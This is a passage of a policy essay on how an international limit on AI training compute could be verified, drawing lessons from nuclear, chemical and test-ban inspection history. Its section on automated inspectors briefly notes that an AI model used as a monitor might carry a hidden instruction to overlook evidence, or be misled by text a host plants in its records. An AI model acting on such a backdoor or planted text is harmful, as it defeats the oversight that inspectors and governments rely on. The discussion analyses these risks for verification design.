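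South Africa built seven nuclear devices and secretly dismantled them by 1991, before the inspectors came, according to an inspection participant's account published by SIPRI (2023), a research institute in Stockholm. Inspectors had worked in the country for more than a year before its president told them and the world about the bombs in 1993. South Africa then invited the IAEA to all the sites involved and opened the enrichment plant's old operating records, which few governments would show to foreigners. Inspectors used these records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have made, and found this consistent with the amount South Africa declared.

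The Soviet biological weapons programme never had to face inspectors of this kind. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but created no body to verify the ban. A country with a complaint could take it to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Moscow signed the convention and then expanded its work on anthrax, plague and smallpox, much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but no outside body had the authority to inspect the site. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

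The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet it took about fifteen years for one of its directors to reach the West. A hidden data centre might need only a few dozen staff, so there is even less reason to count on a whistleblower to expose it.

### The right to demand an inspection

The negotiators of the chemical weapons ban included challenge inspections to deal with hidden sites, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop one. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, and there still appears to have been no request by late November 2026.

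Governments do suspect violations. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain asked Russia to explain the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, whom they believe it poisoned with the toxin epibatidine. In a statement, Germany (2026) accused Russia of running a second, undeclared chemical weapons programme. Yet the five countries used the convention's clarification procedure, which involves written questions but no inspectors. Russia replied eight days later, and in May France wrote to the OPCW again, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

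They may have been right not to demand an inspection. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* quotes the chemist Marc-Michael Blum, who thinks an ordinary laboratory probably made the poison and could have removed the traces before inspectors arrived. An inspection that finds nothing is worse for the accuser than no inspection, because the suspect can present the result as proof of innocence. The accuser may also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and can expect a demand to inspect one of its own sites in return.

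Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, states should first try to settle doubts by consultation whenever possible, though they keep the right to demand an inspection. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, writes that the OPCW deliberately avoided calling administrative failures "non-compliance", to prevent political quarrels, and offered help instead. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, thinks this approach worked well until chemical attacks in Syria divided the members. The OPCW improvised special missions for harder cases, in Syria and elsewhere. The OPCW (2025) has reminded its members that its staff cannot begin an investigation without a request.

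*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing suspected weapons sites. Syria would then have had to admit inspectors or openly break the treaty. Nobody requested one, and large stocks stayed hidden until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In South Africa and Russia, too, most of the truth came out after political change. Syria had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. The new government is helping the OPCW to visit them.

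An inspection right also becomes harder to use when nobody uses it. By May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not named a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies. Reuters' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported that the organisation is short of a quarter of its annual budget of 83 million euros, mainly because of unpaid American dues, and may have to suspend its work in Syria.

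A compute agreement would do better to copy the Additional Protocol and make short-notice visits to undeclared places routine. If each side expected a certain number of visits every year, and the verification body chose some of the places itself, a visit would no longer amount to an accusation. Companies would dislike this, and inspectors would spend many days in warehouses where nothing is hidden, but the alternative is a right to exceptional inspections that governments are afraid to invoke.

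### Finding hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of a compute limit into three problems: preventing monitored chips from doing forbidden work, preventing new chips from going to unmonitored places, and finding the chips that are already outside the system. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip.) Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that these focused more on the first problem than on the other two.

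Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden chips fails first as the compute threshold falls. Inspectors can monitor a known chip whatever the threshold, and new AI chips come from so few factories that inspectors can track them from the start. But a lower threshold makes smaller sites dangerous, and these are hard to distinguish from sites with other uses. The argument is sound, though it may overrate the other two solutions. Those ultimately rely on cutting off a site's electricity or halting chip production, which inspectors could do only if a government let them. Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement.

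Epoch AI has used public information to catalogue facilities that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large, visible sites, so the other 85 per cent are not necessarily hidden. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner does not establish where the chips are. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten suppose that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be hard to hide in one place because they would draw about a gigawatt, but they could be spread across 10,000 shipping containers.

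Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips comparable to the H100 draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 43 per cent of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A data centre that draws 1 MW can use the same chillers as a hotel or a supermarket. The last two columns below assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier examples.

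| Chips | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hotel's | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning units | 9½ months | 79 years |

The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the figure applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that active concealment could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

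The gap in satellite detection is worrying but perhaps tolerable for a training limit of 10^26 FLOP. A violator who trains for a year would need about 7,900 chips to exceed it, and a site with that many chips is close to the size that satellites can find. Exceeding a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take only a single container of chips parked behind a factory, which satellites are unlikely to detect.

Other sensors have similar limitations. Wasil and colleagues are optimistic about infrared images because chips give off so much heat, but 100 chips give off no more heat than many ordinary businesses. Electricity records could reveal a large, steady load of the kind that looked suspicious at Tarmiya. But somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide already draw more than 10 MW, as do many factories, and a violator can run its own generator. The records also belong to utilities in the suspected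 country. Aircraft can observe more than satellites but need permission to fly over. Microphones and seismic sensors can help confirm a suspicion about an underground site, but only if somebody places them nearby.

The best hiding place may be a site that inspectors already visit, as Tuwaitha was. A hundred extra chips would add only 0.1 per cent to the power of a 100 MW data centre, and the building's cooling would not look suspicious. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors compare each data centre with its building plans, look for secret rooms, and search the areas that supposedly contain no chips. Inspectors could start without any new technology, but an agreement that let them see only the declared racks would be a poor one because it would prevent these searches.

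If the parties really can track all new chips, the search for old ones is a problem mainly at the start, because chips wear out and nobody could legally replace them. Hidden plutonium, by contrast, lasts for thousands of years. But better training methods would let the remaining hidden chips do more. If these methods improve fourfold a year, the container that today takes nine and a half months to do 10^24 FLOP of training could, a year from now, match the result in about ten weeks. It would have lost only a few chips to breakdowns by then.

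### Records, informants and the country as a whole

Small sites are hard to detect with sensors, so inspectors would need information from people and documents. Data centres also require transformers, cooling systems and network equipment, and Baker and colleagues suggest asking the suppliers. The IAEA did something similar in 2002, when it reviewed every contract to export goods to Iraq. Baute found this useful for identifying suspicious purchases but far from enough to know what was happening inside the country. Procurement records are more useful for deciding where to inspect than as a substitute for inspection, and a small site's purchases would attract little attention.

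Intelligence has a mixed record. It led inspectors to the magnets in 1991, and later that year to two buildings in Baghdad full of papers on the weapons programme, including payrolls that showed the programme's size. In 2002, after four years without inspections, Western governments relied on defectors, satellite images and reports of attempted purchases, and wrongly concluded that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned that November. By March 2003 they had made 247 inspections at 147 sites and found no evidence of a revival, and American searchers found nothing after the invasion that contradicted them. Baute points out that informants can embellish or invent stories that nobody can check from outside. A verification body should accept tips from governments and then send its own inspectors to check them.

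Interviews work only if inspectors can choose whom to meet. Until 1995 Iraq usually offered a single spokesman for each technical subject. Then Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised the weapons programmes, defected, and Iraq rushed to release documents and make its scientists available before he could reveal what he knew. His defection achieved more than years of requests had. An AI agreement could make defections more likely by offering whistleblowers money, asylum and a safe way to make contact, though the Soviet case is a reason not to rely on them.

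The IAEA's approach of evaluating a state as a whole would suit AI quite well, because no single search method is good enough. Analysts would first list the ways a particular country could break the limit, such as not declaring old chips, building a secret factory or renting capacity abroad. They would compare chip production and imports with the register, and the electricity supplied with the amount that known uses account for. They would also watch for groups of leading engineers who stopped publishing and changed employer together. They could check whether a country's models were better than its declared training could account for. A new training method might explain such a difference, so inspectors could ask about it and perhaps visit, but it would not be enough to accuse the country of breaking the limit.

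Finding undeclared AI compute would be harder than finding an undeclared nuclear programme. Nuclear material is rare outside a few industries, whereas thousands of firms own AI chips and have innocent reasons to buy more. Analysts' judgements about what is undeclared would also be less objective than a count of serial numbers, and each superpower would distrust analysts who relied on the other's intelligence.

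After several years of consistent records and unannounced visits, a verification body could say with some confidence that a country had no hidden site capable of a training run of 10^26 FLOP. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it could say only that it had found no sign of a violation. This would be weak evidence of compliance, because a site capable of a run that size could be as small as a shipping container.

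## Inspecting without exposing secrets

Surprise visits, staff interviews and searches for secret rooms would show inspectors much that is unrelated to a compute limit. Even a government keeping to the limit may refuse such inspections, because its rival could exploit what the inspectors learn. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this risk is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their arms.

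### How an agreement can fail when both sides want it

Coe and Vaynman imagine one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. Their argument goes like this:

1. Arming is expensive, and two rivals would both be better off if they could reach the same settlement without it.
2. Fear of cheating doesn't explain why they fail to, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by giving the other side enough access.
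3. The access has to make detection likely enough that cheating isn't worth trying.
4. The same access may expose other things, such as how to attack a base or how weak an army really is.
5. If it exposes too much, the monitoring state will gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement, and it can't credibly promise to hold back. The host will therefore accept only so much access.
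6. If the least access that would reassure the monitor is more than the host can safely give, no agreement is possible.

Leaving out the discounting of future gains, their condition for step 3 is

[p + τ(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds before anyone responds, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. S is the reward that a cheat loses when found out, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. Suppose p is 20 per cent, G is 30, k is 1 and S is 10. The right-hand side is 5, so τ must be at least 37.5 per cent. If the host can safely accept access that gives monitors a 60 per cent chance of detection, the two sides have room to negotiate. If it can accept only 30 per cent, they have no room to negotiate, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

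If access exposed nothing else, the two sides could therefore always agree, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three very different settings. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence did exploit UNSCOM, the UN inspection mission. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, and the most successful limits covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

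These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure measures their size, not how often the trade-off was decisive. Coe and Vaynman also argue that domestic opposition to treaties matters only because safe and sufficient monitoring is usually unavailable. That seems too simple, since some opponents dislike the limit itself.

### Where AI chips fall

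Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* classifies 24 technologies to find which suffer most from this problem. It sorts them by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and the civilian economy use them. Technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart require closer inspection, and inspecting widely used ones exposes more unrelated secrets.

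| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: agreements with many forms of verification | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Their theory fits the cases well, but they classified the cases themselves, so the fit deserves some caution. The theory does explain why countries let inspectors into nuclear plants. Those plants are hard to judge from outside, but an inspector inside one learns little about the rest of the country's forces or industry.

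AI chips share features with dead zone technologies, since banks, hospitals and armies all use them and a forbidden training run looks much like a legal one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) places them somewhere between the extremes, because a large training cluster is a conspicuous industrial installation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic and proposes that states keep their training clusters separate from the chips that run military AI, so that inspecting the clusters reveals little about the military chips. This would be fairly cheap to arrange for new sites. But a government could train a forbidden model on the military chips if inspectors stayed away from them, so separation would reduce the number of sensitive inspections, but some would still be needed.

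### What an inspector might learn

Inspectors at a data centre could pick up several kinds of secret:

- **The model's weights**, which are its parameters. Those of Llama 3.1 would fit on a portable drive. Whoever copies them gets the result of the whole training run.
- **Training methods and data.** A valuable method may be short enough for an engineer to memorise.
- **The reliability of the chips.** Daley points out that outages reveal how dependable a country's computing is. Repair records would tell American officials a good deal about China's own chips.
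- **Military and intelligence workloads**, including where they run, when they are busiest, and how quickly the government could take over more chips in a crisis.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains what it calls demonstrable control by comparing a portable drive, which guards can search for at the door, with an inspector's memory, which they can't search. A host can choose the direction and resolution of a fixed camera and check what it recorded. The host can also decide where an inspector walks and confiscate her notes, but it can't show what she remembers.

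### Managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host country can restrict what inspectors see during a challenge inspection. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of listed chemicals. It may also ask the inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is happening in the places it closes off. Britain rehearsed such inspections at its own military sites before the convention existed, but no one has yet tested these rules in a real challenge inspection.

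The convention also restricts what inspectors can do with the information afterwards. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the Director-General can waive their immunity so that a court can try them for a leak. A special commission handles disputes between states about breaches. These rules probably deter an inspector from selling a company's formula. They do less to deter one who passes information to her own government, which is unlikely to prosecute her. The organisation also accepts no liability for leaks by its staff.

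Much of this would transfer easily to data centres. Hosts could cover screens and cabling, inspectors could choose cabinets at random, and technicians could open servers just far enough to show the serial numbers. These measures would work for counting chips and looking for hidden rooms. The convention's timetable would suit AI less well, because a host can keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they land, long enough to wipe every disk. Covering equipment also doesn't help when inspectors need to know what the chips computed, because that is the information the host wants to keep secret.

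*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the IAEA's duty to take every precaution to protect industrial secrets. But it also proposes sending unfiltered reports to both governments, which a Chinese company could reasonably regard as a channel to its American competitors.

### A device that answers yes or no

The simplest way to protect a secret is to use an instrument too crude to record it. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so a basic neutron counter was enough to tell them apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable measurement of potential harm that experts everywhere would accept. That is a fair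 point, but a limit on compute avoids the problem because inspectors would not need to measure harm.

Inspecting a warhead itself requires better instruments, and their readings would reveal its design. An information barrier takes those readings, compares them with agreed criteria without displaying them, and shows only whether the object passed.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed an information barrier, which hides classified measurements from inspectors, in the Trilateral Initiative, a project to let the IAEA check plutonium from dismantled weapons. A joint team began work in December 1997, according to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. Russian scientists built the resulting device, the AVNG, at their weapons laboratory in Sarov and demonstrated it to American and Russian observers in June 2009 (*AVNG System Demonstration*).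 An operator placed a container of plutonium in the machine, inside a room shielded against radio signals, and closed the door. Detectors measured the plutonium's neutrons and gamma rays, but the observers saw only red or green lights.

Observers can't rely on a green light if the host has rigged the machine. *AVNG authentication features* describes several precautions against this. In its open mode, the AVNG displayed the full measurements of unclassified plutonium, so observers could check that it worked before it switched to showing only lights. They also knew the design, and the measurements were made in random order so that the host couldn't prepare the machine for a particular item. In an earlier American demonstration, Russian visitors chose a sample for a second measurement and watched the system shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier (*The Fissile Material Transparency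 Technology Demonstration*).

The AVNG showed that former enemies could agree on a device and get it to work. But that took more than eleven years, and the initiative had ended seven years earlier without any inspections. The trial also left open how both sides can trust the same device. In *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, MacArthur, Langner and colleagues describe two "seemingly contradictory" demands, that the device release no secrets and that the monitors be able to believe its results. The host wants to build the device and keep it after it has measured a warhead, but the monitors also want to build it, and to take it apart afterwards. A hidden circuit could work perfectly in open mode and give false results in secure mode, and the unclassified test items may be quite unlike a real warhead.

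One remedy is to build ten identical copies of the measuring instrument. The monitors pick one at random for the inspection and take the other nine home before any of them has measured a secret. If the host has altered one copy, there is only a 10 per cent chance that the monitors will use it, and if it has altered all ten, the monitors have nine to examine. This works only if an examination would reveal the change. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser therefore built a radiation detector around the 6502, the processor of the Apple II computer. The chip dates from 1975, when nobody had a reason to sabotage it for this purpose. An expert can inspect its few thousand transistors under a microscope, but an H100, a chip used to train AI, has 80 billion.

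Another approach avoids recording the secret at all. In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed that the host should load each detector in advance with a hidden count, chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring it to an agreed total. If the total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead adds 300 at one detector, the host loads 700 there. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to 1,000, which reveals nothing about its design, while a fake that adds only 200 at that detector brings it to 900. The inspector decides at random which detectors to use on the suspect item and which on a warhead known to be real, so the host can't load a detector to suit a fake.

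### Isolated machines

A trusted cluster is an information barrier on a larger scale. It repeats part of a training run and reports only a pass or a fail. At 2025 prices, 64 chips cost about $2 million, so guarding and shielding the cluster and agreeing on its design would probably cost more than the hardware. If the two sides built a neutral data centre together, both could watch the construction and share guard duty, but each would have to send its most valuable models to a building where the other side's guards also worked.

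Confidential computing replaces some of the guards with encryption. In *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for testing private models on private questions, each side encrypts its material so that it can be decrypted only inside a protected area of the chip. This typically slows a large model by a few per cent, so it adds by far the least computing overhead of the options for a company and an examiner who broadly trust each other.

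Confidential computing is vulnerable to a host with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, university researchers reported that equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars, connected to a server's memory, could extract the secret keys that protect secure areas on current Intel and AMD processors. A government could do the same in its own data centres, so between rivals confidential computing is useful mainly inside a room that both sides guard.

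The equipment around the chips poses the same problem of trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust, but somebody would still have to analyse the records.

### Commitments and proofs

A cryptographic commitment binds a developer to a record without revealing it. The usual form is a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every entry in its training log, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and gives that hash to the inspectors. They can later ask for any entry, and the developer proves that the entry belongs to the original log by supplying one hash for each level of the tree. The other entries stay hidden because the proof contains only hashes. For a log of a billion entries, the tree has 30 levels and the proof is about a kilobyte.

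*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses such trees to check a model's answers by opening a few points in the calculation. The method takes little computation and the cryptography is mature. As with missing chips, about 300 random checks would probably expose a log with 1 per cent false entries. But each check reveals an entry to somebody, and a commitment shows only that the developer hasn't changed the log since committing to it, not that the log was complete.

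A zero-knowledge proof goes further and shows that a calculation followed agreed rules without revealing any of its data. This is close to ideal for secrecy, but it still takes far too much computation for large training runs. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove one training step for a model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove, and Llama 3.1 is about 40,000 times larger than their model.

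*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes limits on quick verification when a claim depends on an outside judgement or measurement, such as a laboratory test of a new drug. Counting the operations in a declared run mostly avoids this problem because it is pure arithmetic. But even with faster proofs, inspectors would still need meters, seals or visits to check whether the same chips also did something else, because that is a physical question.

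### Automated inspectors

Maintenance logs, source code and staff messages are hard to check with a fixed formula, and a human who reads them will remember them. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) suggests that an AI model could read such material instead, keep no memory of it, and give only a permitted kind of answer. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) run a model inside confidential hardware for this purpose. In a compute inspection, the model might read a month of repair records and report whether they explain a missing day of work.

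The idea would take little computing, but it is still at the research stage. It also brings back the problem of trusting a shared device, which is harder to solve for a model than for a 6502 processor. Experts can examine the processor, but nobody can yet read a model's parameters well enough to rule out a hidden instruction to overlook certain evidence. The host could also plant text in its records to mislead the model.

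Even a model that answers truthfully can reveal too much. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one possibility among 1,024, so an inspector who could keep asking whether a site had more than some number of chips would soon know roughly how many it had. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that disclosures can accumulate during an exchange even when the transcript is accurate, and that broken-off exchanges can also reveal information. Testing can't fully establish that a model is safe from leaks. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) explains that one prompt is enough to show that a model leaks, but a guarantee has to cover every prompt the rules allow. The parties should therefore fix the questions, and how often inspectors may ask them, before the model receives any information. For now it would be unwise to use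 such a model for anything more than directing human inspectors where to look.

### Does better analysis make inspection harder to accept?

Daley argues that technical improvements in verification can make agreement harder to reach. Better analysis makes it easier to detect a forbidden training run, but also easier to infer secrets from innocent data, so the host releases less. The monitoring state then becomes less certain and asks for more access, while domestic opponents use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.

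Kimpson's monitor uses recordings of a chip's supply current to detect hidden training within seconds, but the same recordings show when the chip is processing prompts and when it is generating answers, which indicates how busy a service is. Daley adds that regular compliance reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could store the reports until better systems could analyze them. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* reached a similar conclusion in 2021, finding that of the four technologies it assessed, only AI seemed likely on balance to make agreements harder. But neither work measures the benefit of better monitoring against the harm of exposing secrets, so the claim that the harm can outweigh the benefit is plausible but unproven.

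The strongest reply is that the analysis can take place behind the barrier. A power meter that records one value a second produces about 2.6 million readings a month, and a clever rival could learn a lot from them. If a sealed device analyses the readings and reports only "consistent" or "inconsistent" once a month, three years of reports contain at most 36 bits of information, and no future system can extract more than that from them. Better analysis inside the device improves detection without revealing more to inspectors. It should also reduce false alarms, each of which forces an innocent host to reveal more to clear itself. Better analysis of satellite images helps too, because states collect those anyway and can request less access if they learn more from outside.

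Daley accepts the principle, which he calls "filterability", but regards it as unproven for AI chips against a hostile state. He is right, because the reply depends on a device that both sides trust, and the AVNG's builders never fully solved the problem of trust for a much simpler machine. A rival can also combine even a few bits of disclosed information with what its spies already know. His warning is much more convincing against agreements that would hand raw records to the other government than against those that release only an agreed result.

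## When the experts are the parties' own nationals

A sealed device still needs people to build it, install it and interpret its output. Under a limit agreed between the United States and China, most of those people would be American or Chinese, since few other countries have many engineers who have run a cluster of 100,000 chips. Each government would distrust about half of these experts because they would be citizens of the country whose compliance it wanted to verify.

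### Why governments distrust national experts, and use them anyway

People often put the problem down to "bias", but that word covers at least five different worries:

- An expert may be loyal to her country and read an ambiguous record in its favour, without ever telling a lie.
- She may collect secrets for her government at the sites she visits.
- She may be honest but afraid, because her government can end her career or make life hard for her relatives.
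- She may be honest and unafraid and still convince nobody on the other side, who have no way of knowing that she is.
- Experts from both sides may prefer to overlook a breach, perhaps because their jobs depend on the agreement, or because both governments want to exceed the limit.

Some of these problems depend on where the expert works. A Chinese engineer who inspects a data centre in China may be tempted to hide a breach. In Nevada she would have no Chinese breach to hide, but she could take what she learned back to China. Sending inspectors across the border therefore reduces the risk of a cover-up but increases the risk of spying, and it does little about fear or suspicion.

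Even unfounded suspicion can do harm. In January 2021 American prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding ties to China, and a year later they dropped the case. Many American AI researchers were born in China. An American government might hesitate to put any of them on an inspection team, although they would be the best people to read Chinese maintenance logs and interview Chinese technicians.

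National experts have several advantages, including language. Someone who has run a large cluster also knows what an ordinary fault looks like, which an official from a neutral country may not. A government also gives more weight to a finding from its own specialists than to the same finding from strangers. The negotiations for a nuclear test ban between 1958 and 1963 show both the advantages and the worries.

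### The experts' plan of 1958

The test-ban talks began with a Conference of Experts, which met in Geneva on 1 July 1958 to work out how to detect a secret nuclear test. Eisenhower had described such studies as preliminaries to putting political decisions into effect. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet side took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans thought the scientists were there to find out whether a treaty was feasible. Moscow sent a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, along with its scientists, and the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

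The Western scientists weren't entirely independent either. At a planning meeting before the conference, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Secretary of State explained that the United States would supply the chairman and choose the members from other countries. Those members would serve as individual experts rather than as representatives of their governments.

Evidence could still change the Soviet scientists' position. They offered theoretical figures for how far away an instrument could pick up the sound of an explosion. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter distances, which the Soviet side accepted. Agreement on using aircraft to collect radioactive dust, a politically sensitive subject, took longer. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes several weeks of delay while the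 Soviet scientists apparently waited for instructions. They then agreed to flights by the host country's own aircraft with foreign observers on board.

Even a meeting about instruments gave each side something to report to its intelligence service. When the Soviet scientists argued for putting all four detection methods at every station, Scoville, who worked for the CIA, inferred that this was very likely what they did at home.

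Underground tests were the hardest to detect because they resemble earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station should be upwards. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the first movement at some stations should be downwards. The experts wanted clear readings of this first movement from at least five stations.

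Western scientists calculated that applying that test worldwide to explosions of one kiloton (equal to a thousand tonnes of TNT) would require about 650 stations. The Soviet side proposed about 100. The two sides agreed on a plan for explosions of five kilotons and above, with 160 to 170 control posts on land, each staffed by about 30 specialists, and around ten ships. Between 15 and 20 of the posts would be in the Soviet Union. The network would still leave some events unidentified each year (about 20 by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one), and inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious ones.

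Raising the minimum size of test to be detected from one kiloton to five cut the number of posts needed by about three-quarters. Scientists could calculate that reduction, but they could not determine by measurement whether it was worth the risk of missing smaller tests. They also did not settle who would work at the posts or who could order an inspection.

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower welcomed its finding that supervision was technically possible (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). He called the finding all the more important because the Soviet experts agreed with it, and a panel of neutral scientists could hardly have provided that agreement.

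### New data from one side

The plan for detecting underground tests was based on data from a single explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. In October 1958 the United States set off two larger underground explosions, of 5 and 19 kilotons. The first motion of the seismic waves was harder to detect than the experts had assumed, so the planned network would leave many more earthquakes unidentified. The American delegation presented the new data in Geneva on 5 January 1959.

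The United States presented the data without proposing what to do about them. Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), which draws on records of the negotiations and interviews with many of the participants, identifies several reasons for the haste. Eisenhower wanted to tell the other side the truth, opponents of a ban would probably have leaked the data anyway, and some officials doubted that the departments in Washington could agree on any reasonable proposal.

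Two days later the American delegate, James Wadsworth, asked for a technical working group to study the figures. Tsarapkin refused, arguing that scientists could always discover something new and that political negotiations needed a fixed basis. He also accused the United States of using the data to justify sending ten times as many inspection groups. Wadsworth later wrote that the talks never completely recovered.

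The data were genuine, and designing the network without them would have been a mistake. But Soviet officials had some reason to be wary. The explosions took place at an American test site, American scientists analysed the results, and their conclusion called for more frequent foreign inspections in the Soviet Union. Even an honest expert in that position needs to give the other side a way to repeat the work.

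The two sides' scientists did examine the question together late in 1959, but they failed to agree and wrote separate accounts. Eisenhower then complained of "politically guided" Soviet experts, though sixteen months earlier he had treated Soviet experts' agreement as a reason for confidence.

### Who would work at the control posts

Meanwhile, the diplomats were arguing about who would staff the posts. The first Western plan gave each post 61 people and barred citizens of the host country from all but administrative and support work, so they could hold no technical jobs. The whole network would have needed about 10,000 people, more than twice the staff of the UN Secretariat. Under the first Soviet plan, all the specialists would have come from the host country, and one or two foreign controllers would have sealed the instruments, countersigned the reports and recorded any disagreement.

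Western scientists feared that the host would tamper with posts it ran. At most stations, switching a few wires could turn an upward first motion into a downward one, making an explosion look like an earthquake. At one point the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built the American bombs, held that nobody could rely on any instrument operated by Soviet technicians. Tsarapkin objected that most international organisations drew their staff mainly from the West, so an "international" post in the Soviet Union would in practice be a Western one.

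The two sides then moved towards each other for more than a year:

| Date | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1958 | No host nationals in technical jobs | All specialists from the host country, with one or two foreign controllers |
| Early 1959 | No change | Four or five foreign controllers |
| May to July 1959 | Some host nationals, then a split into thirds: Soviet, British and American, and other countries | Questions about who would fill the last third |
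| December 1959 | No fixed formula for the last third | Thirds accepted, with the last one divided equally between Western allies, Soviet allies and uncommitted countries |
| June 1960 | A British offer to balance the last third between the interests of the two sides | No agreement |

By then, the West and the Soviet Union were disagreeing about how to choose ten of the 30 specialists at a post. The West also insisted that the head of the post be a foreigner, while the Soviet Union insisted on a host national.

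The Soviet concession of early 1959 may have been more valuable than Western negotiators acknowledged. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes just over four people working 40 hours each. One or two foreign controllers would have left the instruments unwatched for more than half the week, while four or five could have watched them around the clock. To catch a switched wire, a foreign witness needs to be in the room, understand the equipment, and have a way of reporting that her hosts can't block, but foreigners don't need to be a majority of the staff.

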